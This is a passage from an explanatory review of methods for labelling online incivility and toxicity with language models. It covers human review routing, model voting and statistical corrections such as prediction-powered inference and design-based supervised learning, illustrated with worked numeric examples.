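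Confidence scores have also done poorly in later tests. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) examined Jev, a model whose confidence scores had been adjusted to match its accuracy. The researchers wanted at least 85% of the labels with a confidence of 0.9 or more to be correct. Jev met that target on only six of 14 tasks, and on predicting toxicity in conversations, 61% of those labels were correct.

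*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* compared several signals on 898 conversations that people had already labelled. Ministral, an open model with 14 billion parameters, labelled each conversation and scored it from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, such as escalation, dismissiveness and signs of agreement. A small classifier, the "validator", learned from the human labels which combinations of scores tended to occur when Ministral's label was wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

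| Conversations sent to people | Number sent | Model errors | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence below the best cutoff | 15 | 42 | 6 | 36 |
| Classifier using confidence and label | 101 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| A second model gives a different label | 87 | 78 | 4 | 74 |
| Validator using the eight scores | 80 | 78 | 54 | 24 |

The researchers prefer the validator because it found 69% of the errors, compared with 14% for a simple confidence cutoff. But the rows start from different labels. The first two have 42 errors and the others 78, apparently because the researchers used a separate prompt to ask for confidence, and that prompt gave more accurate labels. The classifier using confidence and label ends with fewer errors than the validator, although people have to read 21 more conversations. Stated confidence alone is still a weak signal, and the comparison shows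 that a better prompt can remove as many errors as better routing.

### When models differ, and when they don't

On GitHub, using a second model to find errors worked worse than reviewing conversations at random. Qwen disagreed with Ministral on 87 conversations, which contained only four of Ministral's 78 errors, while a random sample of 87 would have contained about eight. Because there were only two possible labels, Qwen must have made the other 74 errors too.

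This doesn't necessarily contradict Nakamura and colleagues, who found that models differ most on texts that also divide people. Differences between models can reveal that a text or a coding rule is ambiguous, but not an error that the models share. Nakamura and colleagues also compared 13 models, which gives a finer signal than comparing two models of similar size.

Their procedure uses the differences mainly to improve the codebook:

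1. Researchers write a codebook and apply it by hand to a small random sample, revising any rules that prove unclear.
2. They have several models label further texts, and drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another.
3. People read the texts on which the remaining models differ, and revise the codebook until clearer rules no longer resolve the differences.
4. The models label the whole collection, and people judge how ambiguous the texts are in another random subset.

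For incivility, the third step would send a person comments such as "Can you read?" if models disagreed on whether they were insults or questions. It would probably miss the many polite replies that contain "you", because all seven models that Yue and Vance compared over-flag them, and a reply that every model labels uncivil is not sent to a person. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a way to choose the next quality check for a label, likewise notes that methods for routing work between people and models do not directly address persistent shared bias.

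People can find errors that all the models share only by checking comments on which the models agree, and a random sample is the simplest way to include such comments. Suppose three models all flag the same 140 comments, of which 80 are uncivil and 60 are not. A random 50 of these would contain about 21 false alarms, enough to reveal the problem. Shared misses are harder to find because they are spread among many civil comments. If 2% of the comments that every model labels civil are really uncivil, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. With a sample of 200, the chance falls below 2%.

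### Several models vote

In the election study, Wang and colleagues combined the labels of three models by majority vote and compared the result with the crowd workers' majority on 1,000 random posts. For hate speech, combinations of three models had an average kappa of 0.43, which is higher than the average of about 0.38 for the six models individually but lower than GPT-4o's 0.46. Combinations of five models did slightly worse than combinations of three.

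Voting removes errors that only one model makes. If three models each wrongly flag 10% of civil comments and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will wrongly flag only 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they all flag the same 10%, the vote removes none of these errors. The modest improvement on hate speech suggests that the models often disagree with the crowd on the same texts. Wang and colleagues found that combinations of models from different families tended to do best, as one would expect if related models share more errors.

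On average, the votes identified 64% of the posts that the crowd considered hateful. If only about 60 of the 1,000 posts were hateful, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points. The researchers also used these 1,000 posts to choose the best combination of models for the final labels, so its measured performance on them is probably slightly too high. A second random sample, set aside until the combination had been chosen, would give a fairer estimate.

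### Whose threshold counts

All these arrangements rely on people to settle doubtful cases, and different people settle them differently. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared decisions by 863 registered users, a platform's AI system and professional moderators on the same ten comments from the news portal AOL. The comments covered violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and the exposure of private information. The AI system and the moderators had made their decisions during normal operation, while the users answered a survey later.

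| | Share published | Agreement with users | Kappa with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 66% | – | – |
| AI system | 70% | 65% | 0.19 |
| Professional moderators | 50% | 54% | 0.09 |

Users agreed more with the AI system than with the moderators, but agreed little with either. This is partly because the AI system published seven of the ten comments and the moderators published five, so a user who published everything would have matched the AI system more often. The AI system's decision to publish was also less final than the moderators', because the comment then went to a moderator for checking.

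Ten comments are too few to show much about each kind of incivility, and the company ran the survey itself with volunteers who saw no surrounding discussion. The users' reasons are more informative for research on incivility. In 35% of their decisions to publish, users said the comment was toxic but not enough to justify removing it, and in another 8% they appealed to free speech. Users wanted the comment removed in only 34% of all decisions, but they objected to it in about 57% when the comments they called toxic but would still publish are included.

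A researcher who uses moderation decisions as reference labels would count far fewer comments as uncivil than one who asks about tone. Similarly, a former moderator who settles differences in an annotation project may judge whether a comment should stay online, even when the codebook asks whether it is disrespectful. A model that follows the codebook will then appear to flag too many comments.

### Savings in labels and in exposure to abuse

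The arrangements differ greatly in how much work they leave to people. The next table shows the invented model from above applied to 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are uncivil. With routing, people label the 1,000 comments with the lowest model confidence, 30% of which are uncivil, plus a random 500 of the rest. With voting, they check a random 1,000.

| Arrangement | Human decisions | Uncivil comments read |
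|---|---|---|
| Review | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Double labelling | 11,100 | 1,000, of which 200 twice |
| Routing | 1,500 | about 340 |
| Voting | 1,000 | about 100 |

Routing cuts human decisions by 85% compared with full review, but it cuts exposure to uncivil comments by only 66%, because the doubtful comments sent to people are more likely than others to be uncivil. Full review is hard to recommend because people must read every comment, including all the abuse, and their labels shift towards the model's.

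In the election study, three workers labelled each of 1,000 posts. Having three workers label all 97,696 posts would have cost about $38,000, based on Wang and colleagues' estimate of $130 per worker for 1,000 posts. The combination of models that did best on hate speech cost about $1.65 per 1,000 posts, or about $160 for the whole collection.

People had to review only about 1.5% of more than 124,000 GitHub conversations, or roughly 1,900. This excludes the 898 labelled conversations that the validator learned from. It is also uncertain whether the validator finds 69% of errors in the new collection, where toxic conversations are probably much rarer than in the test set.

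Exposure also depends on how bad the comments are. The GitHub validator relied mostly on escalation, subtle criticism and harsh remarks about code. It relied very little on open hostility to a person, which the model usually labelled correctly. People reviewing the validator's doubtful cases would therefore tend to read more tense arguments than crude abuse. If a model refused to label offensive text, people would instead have to label the worst comments in the collection.

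## Correcting results with a sample of human labels

A researcher can estimate how common incivility is, or whether it rises as threads get deeper, without every label being right. They can label the whole collection with a model, have people label a random sample of it, and subtract the average error found in the sample. At least two methods apply this idea to model labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced prediction-powered inference in a paper of that name, and Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed design-based supervised learning in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. Survey statisticians had long used the same arithmetic, which they call the "difference estimator".

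### Subtracting the average error

Suppose a model flags 22% of 100,000 comments as uncivil. People label a random 1,000 of them without seeing the model's labels.

| | People: uncivil | People: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: uncivil** | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| **Model: civil** | 16 | 764 | 780 |
| **Total** | 76 | 924 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 160 comments that people considered civil and missed 16 that they considered uncivil, so it overstates the share of uncivil comments by (160 − 16) / 1,000, or 14.4 percentage points. The corrected share is 22% − 14.4% = 7.6%.

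The correction also works for trends if it uses the error at each point separately. In Yue and Vance's invented example, 10% of comments are toxic at every reply depth, but a model labels 12.5% of opening comments and 17.9% of replies six levels down as toxic. A human-labelled sample would show an average error of about 2.5 points for the opening comments and 7.9 points for the deep replies. Subtracting each error from the measured share gives the true 10% at both depths.

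### Why the model can be wrong

Egami and colleagues correct each comment's label instead of the final share:

corrected label = prediction + (S / π) × (human label − prediction)

The prediction is based on the model's label. S is 1 if people labelled the comment and 0 if they didn't, and π is the comment's probability of being chosen for human labelling. The researcher then averages the corrected labels to get a share, or uses them in a regression in place of the true labels.

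When the model wrongly labels a civil comment uncivil, the prediction is 1 and the human label would be 0. If the comment has a 1% chance of entering the sample, then in 99 out of 100 possible samples nobody checks it and its corrected label stays at 1. In the remaining one, its corrected label is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99. The average over all 100 is (99 × 1 − 99) / 100 = 0, which is the human label. The prediction cancels out whatever its value, so even a terrible model leaves the estimate unbiased, although it makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample.

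The corrected labels are meant only for calculating results about the whole collection. They are useless for deciding whether a particular comment is uncivil, since a label of −99 can't be interpreted.

The prediction can be the language model's own label, but Egami and colleagues train a second, smaller model to predict the human label from that label and other information, such as the comment's length. They divide the collection into several parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the human labels from the other parts. This keeps a comment's human label from influencing the prediction it is later used to correct.

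The method requires the researcher to know every comment's chance of selection, and that chance must be above zero. Several common practices break this rule:

- People label only the comments the model is unsure about, so confident errors have no chance of being found.
- The researcher discards sampled comments on which the human annotators disagree.
- The researcher labels a sample from one year and uses it to correct results for the next.

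Comments do not need equal chances of being selected for human labeling. In the example above, the researcher could have people label 500 of the 22,000 flagged comments and 500 of the 78,000 unflagged ones. About 147 of these 1,000 would be uncivil, a raw share of 15%, which is far too high. Dividing each label by its comment's selection probability (2.3% if flagged, 0.6% if unflagged) brings the estimate back to 7.6% on average.

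### How many human labels a model saves

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Its 95% margin of error depends on how much the model's error varies between comments. In the example, the error is +1 for 16% of comments, −1 for 1.6% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.155, compared with 0.076 × 0.924 = 0.070 for the human labels.

- Simple correction: 1.96 × √(0.155 / 1,000) = ±2.4 points
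- Human labels alone: 1.96 × √(0.070 / 1,000) = ±1.6 points

The researcher would have done better to ignore the model, because its many false alarms add random variation. One sample may contain 140 of them and another 180.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the model's labels a weight, w:

estimate = human share in the sample + w × (model's share in the collection − model's share in the sample)

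A weight of 1 gives the simple correction and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of labels vary together (their covariance) and how much the model's labels vary:

w = covariance / [(1 + n / N) × variance of the model's labels]

Here n is the number of comments that people labelled and N is the number they didn't. The covariance in the example is 0.060 − 0.22 × 0.076 = 0.043, and the variance of the model's labels is 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. The best weight is therefore about 0.25, which reduces the margin to ±1.5 points.

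With this weight, the model's labels correct for a sample that happens to contain too many or too few flagged comments. If the model had flagged 24% of the sample, compared with 22% of all comments, and people had found 8.1% of the sample uncivil, the estimate would be 8.1 + 0.25 × (22 − 24) = 7.6%.

The 100,000 model labels narrow the margin only slightly, from ±1.6 to ±1.5 points, about as much as 180 more human labels would. If a much better model flagged 76 of the 1,000 sampled comments and people agreed with 68 of those flags (a kappa of 0.89), the margin would fall to ±0.8 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 4,650 of them.

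Egami and colleagues found the same thing in real tests of Flan-UL2, an open model from 2023, which they used to estimate how common various labels were. On a toxicity task, the model was right only 57% of the time, and its prevalence estimate was off by 34.8 percentage points. Correcting it with 100 human labels reduced the typical error to 4.9 points, but the typical error with those labels alone was 5.0. On misinformation, where the model was right 78% of the time, the correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 points with human labels alone to 4.3, about as much as adding 35 human labels would.

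Sampling more heavily where errors are more common can reduce the margin of error more than weighting does. In the invented example, labelling 500 flagged and 500 unflagged comments would give a margin of about ±1.3 points, compared with ±1.5 for the best weight with a uniform sample.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods on four datasets, including one of offensive German tweets. They estimated how an outcome such as offensiveness varied with four features of each text, and compared the estimates with those from expert labels for the entire dataset. They tested samples of 200 or more expert labels because the methods were unstable with fewer. On average, both methods came closer to the full-dataset estimates than the sample of expert labels did alone, and design-based supervised learning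 usually did best. But on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not find out why. A researcher can guard against such cases by reporting the result from the human labels alone next to the corrected one.

### Correction by average error rates

An older remedy uses the model's miss rate and false-alarm rate, measured on a random sample, to work backwards from the measured share:

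true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

For the 100,000 comments, the false-alarm rate is 160 / 924 = 17.3% and the miss rate is 16 / 76 = 21.1%. The formula gives (0.22 − 0.173) / 0.616 = 7.6%, the same result as subtracting the average error. The formula works well for estimating a single share when the error rates come from a random sample of the same collection.

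For a trend, the textbook correction divides the measured slope by 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate. This works only if the error rates don't vary with whatever the researcher is comparing. In the invented example with constant toxicity, the average miss rate is 20% and the average false-alarm rate is 8%, so the correction enlarges a false rise from 0.9 to 0.9 / 0.72 = 1.25 points per level.

Yue and Vance found that the same thing happens with real comments. The textbook correction more than doubled the false rise in Claude Haiku's labels for the news comments, from 0.93 to 2.02 percentage points per reply level. Haiku's errors varied with depth, which added about 0.99 points to the slope. The correction divided this by 0.46, enlarging it to 2.14, and adding the crowd's slope of −0.12 gives 2.02.

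Yue and Vance also simulated the correction with 2,000 human labels for 471 combinations of annotator, collection and measured pattern. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval. When the result from the full human labels was taken as the true value, the corrected intervals had coverage below 90% for 89% of the combinations, and the median coverage was 0%.

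Calibration has a similar weakness. The researcher replaces each model score with the share of comments at that score that people call toxic. If 30% of comments with a score of 70 are toxic, every such comment counts as 0.3, whether it opens a thread or appears deep inside one. Across the patterns that Yue and Vance tested, intervals based on calibrated scores contained the true value 21% of the time with 250 human labels and 5% of the time with 8,000. Coverage fell because the additional labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

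### Choosing which comments people label

Threadsafe, Yue and Vance's own method, uses the correction with known sampling probabilities but chooses the comments more carefully. Some comments matter much more to a result than others. A comment far from the average reply depth has a large effect on the slope, and its human label is most informative when the model can't predict it. Threadsafe therefore makes the chance of selection roughly proportional to

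effect on the result × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the predicted probability that people will call the comment toxic. Compare a reply four levels from the average depth, with a p of 0.3, and one that is a single level from the average, with a p of 0.02. The first scores 4 × 0.458 = 1.83 and the second 1 × 0.14 = 0.14, so the first is about 13 times as likely to be chosen.

With a budget of 1,000 human labels, the procedure works as follows:

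1. The language model and some cheap classifiers score every comment.
2. People label 100 comments spread across different scores and depths.
3. A simple statistical model learns to predict the human labels from the scores and each comment's position in the conversation.
4. People label another 900 comments in four rounds of 225. The chances of selection follow the rule above, and the statistical model is refitted with the new labels before each round.
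5. The researcher adds up the predictions for all comments and corrects them with the human labels, each divided by its chance of selection.

Two precautions protect against a bad statistical model. At least a tenth of each round's sampling is spread evenly over the remaining comments, so every comment has some chance of selection. Predictions based on few labels are also moved towards 0.5, so that comments with confident but wrong predictions are not sampled too rarely.

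Yue and Vance tested Threadsafe on seven sets of comments that had been fully labelled by humans. They hid most of the labels and ran 500 simulated studies for each set-up. With 250 human labels, the coverage of Threadsafe's 95% intervals averaged 94.9% and was never below 92%. Coverage averaged 93.1% for design-based supervised learning, with a low of 79%, and 89.1% for PPI++, with a low of 55%. Both of those methods used uniform samples, which contain few comments from short threads, and most of PPI++'s failures were in estimates of how toxicity changes with discussion size.

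With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals were typically 0.75 times as wide as those of design-based supervised learning. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, Threadsafe would need a little over half as many labels for the same precision. Both methods used the same kind of predictions, so the comparison is a fair test of the sampling. But Yue and Vance developed Threadsafe on the same seven sets of comments used in the comparison, although partly with different classifiers, so its advantage could be smaller on a new forum.

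The typical margin of error for the trend with reply depth in the news comments was ±1.34 points per level with 250 labels, ±0.54 with 1,000 and ±0.16 with 8,000. With 1,000 labels, an interval centred on the crowd's slope of −0.12 would run from −0.66 to +0.42, which rules out Haiku's rise of 0.93. Even with 8,000 labels, it would run from −0.28 to +0.04, which is too wide to distinguish a slight fall from no change. Testing whether toxic comments draw toxic replies takes more labels because people have to label both comments in a pair. Detecting a model's error in that test typically takes 8,000 to 16,000 labels.

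Like routing, Threadsafe exposes people to more abuse than a uniform sample of the same size would, because it favours comments that might be toxic.

### When the human labels are in doubt

All these methods move the result towards what human coders would have found, including their mistakes. If the coders overlook sarcasm, the corrected share will leave it out too. Nakamura and colleagues object to treating human labels as the truth, because careful people and capable models often differ on the same ambiguous texts.

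One answer is to treat the corrected figure as an estimate of the share of comments that a particular group of people, following a particular codebook, would call uncivil. The researcher then has to specify the labeling procedure, including how many people label each comment and whether they see the comment it replies to, because a different procedure can give a different result. In Yue and Vance's simulations, the intervals were 1.53 times as wide with one randomly chosen rater per sampled comment as with the crowd's fixed labels, and 1.16 times as wide with the majority label of three raters.

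A second answer is to correct the coders' labels as well. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have ordinary coders label a random sample and an expert decide the correct labels for a random part of it. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which in turn correct the model's. Suppose the coders label 7.6% of 1,000 comments uncivil. The expert reviews a random 250 and changes eight labels from civil to uncivil and three from uncivil to civil. The coders undercounted uncivil comments in this subset by 5 / 250, or 2 percentage points, so the estimate rises to 9.6%.

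The expert has to review some comments that the coders agree on. Many projects send only disagreements to an expert, so they cannot find mistakes that all the coders make. Chew and Williams allow the expert to review disagreements more often, provided that every sampled comment has a known chance of being reviewed.

The method was tested on simulated data and on comments from Wikipedia talk pages. When the coders' labels were informative, its typical error was 10% to 17% lower than when the only human labels were the expert's. That is roughly equivalent to having 23% to 45% more expert labels. The method still treats the expert's judgement as the standard, and another expert might classify some comments differently.

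Nakamura and colleagues go further and do not require a single correct label for every comment. Their ambiguity-aware bounds count the ambiguous comments both ways:

lower bound = clearly uncivil comments / all comments

upper bound = (clearly uncivil comments + ambiguous comments) / all comments

If 60 of 1,000 comments are clearly uncivil and another 50 could reasonably be called either, the share of uncivil comments lies between 6% and 11%.

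Researchers can estimate the share of ambiguous comments without having people review the entire collection. Several models label every comment, and the share on which they disagree is the first estimate. People then judge which comments in a random sample are ambiguous, and the researcher corrects the estimate in the same way as before. Suppose the models disagree on 8% of all comments. In a random sample of 500, they disagree on 40, but people find 60 ambiguous. The corrected share is 8% + (60 − 40) / 500 = 12%.

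The bounds in that case would be 12 points apart, too wide to be very useful if only about 8% of comments are uncivil. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that bounds may be uninformative when ambiguity is widespread, but they still advise people to mark a comment as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another reasonable label. Marking too few comments can make the bounds misleadingly narrow, whereas marking too many only widens them.

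The basic version assumes the labels of unambiguous comments are correct, which is a more serious problem for incivility. If people agree that a reply containing "you" is clearly civil but the models label it uncivil, the reply counts as uncivil in both bounds. Nakamura and colleagues relax this assumption in a supplement.

A researcher can also deal with both problems by asking the human coders to choose among three labels: clearly uncivil, clearly civil, or open to either reading. In the sample of 1,000 from the start of this section, suppose 20 of the 76 uncivil comments and 30 of the 924 civil ones are open to either reading. Counting all 50 as civil gives 5.6% uncivil, and counting them all as uncivil gives 10.6%. Including sampling error from the human labels alone widens the range to about 4.2% to 12.5%. The researcher can correct the model's labels separately towards each figure,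 so the model's mistakes on clear comments do not bias either one.

### From codebook to reported interval

A study of whether incivility rises with reply depth could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Define the target.** The researchers write the codebook and decide whose judgement counts, how many people will label each comment, and whether they will see the earlier comment.
2. **Test the codebook.** They try it out by hand on a small random sample.
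3. **Choose a model and prompt.** They compare several on further comments and clarify any rules that the models' differences show to be unclear. They do not reuse these comments for the final correction, because a prompt chosen to fit them would look more accurate than it is.
4. **Label the collection.** They fix the codebook, prompt and model version, then label every comment. If the model refuses to label one, they give it a provisional value and keep it in the collection, so that people can still draw it in the sample.
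5. **Draw a new random sample.** They record each comment's chance of selection and include enough comments from every depth. Trained coders label the sample without seeing the model's labels. For a comparison of two forums, 500 labels from each would give a margin of about ±3 points for the difference, assuming the error rates in the worked example.
6. **Look for errors that follow the comparison.** They calculate the false-alarm rate and miss rate at each depth, to see whether either could have distorted the uncorrected trend.
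7. **Correct the trend.** They use the known sampling probabilities and a weight suited to the model's accuracy, and compare the interval with the one from human labels alone. If the two are about equally wide, the model has added little.
8. **Allow for ambiguity.** They repeat the correction with the ambiguous comments counted as civil and then as uncivil. For a trend, they also need to consider that ambiguous comments may be civil at one depth and uncivil at another, which can produce a wider range than either calculation.
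9. **Report the result.** They publish the codebook, prompt, model version and sampling probabilities, along with the agreement between coders. The main result is the corrected slope with its 95% interval and the range due to ambiguity, and the uncorrected slope appears beside it so that readers can see how much the human labels changed the finding.
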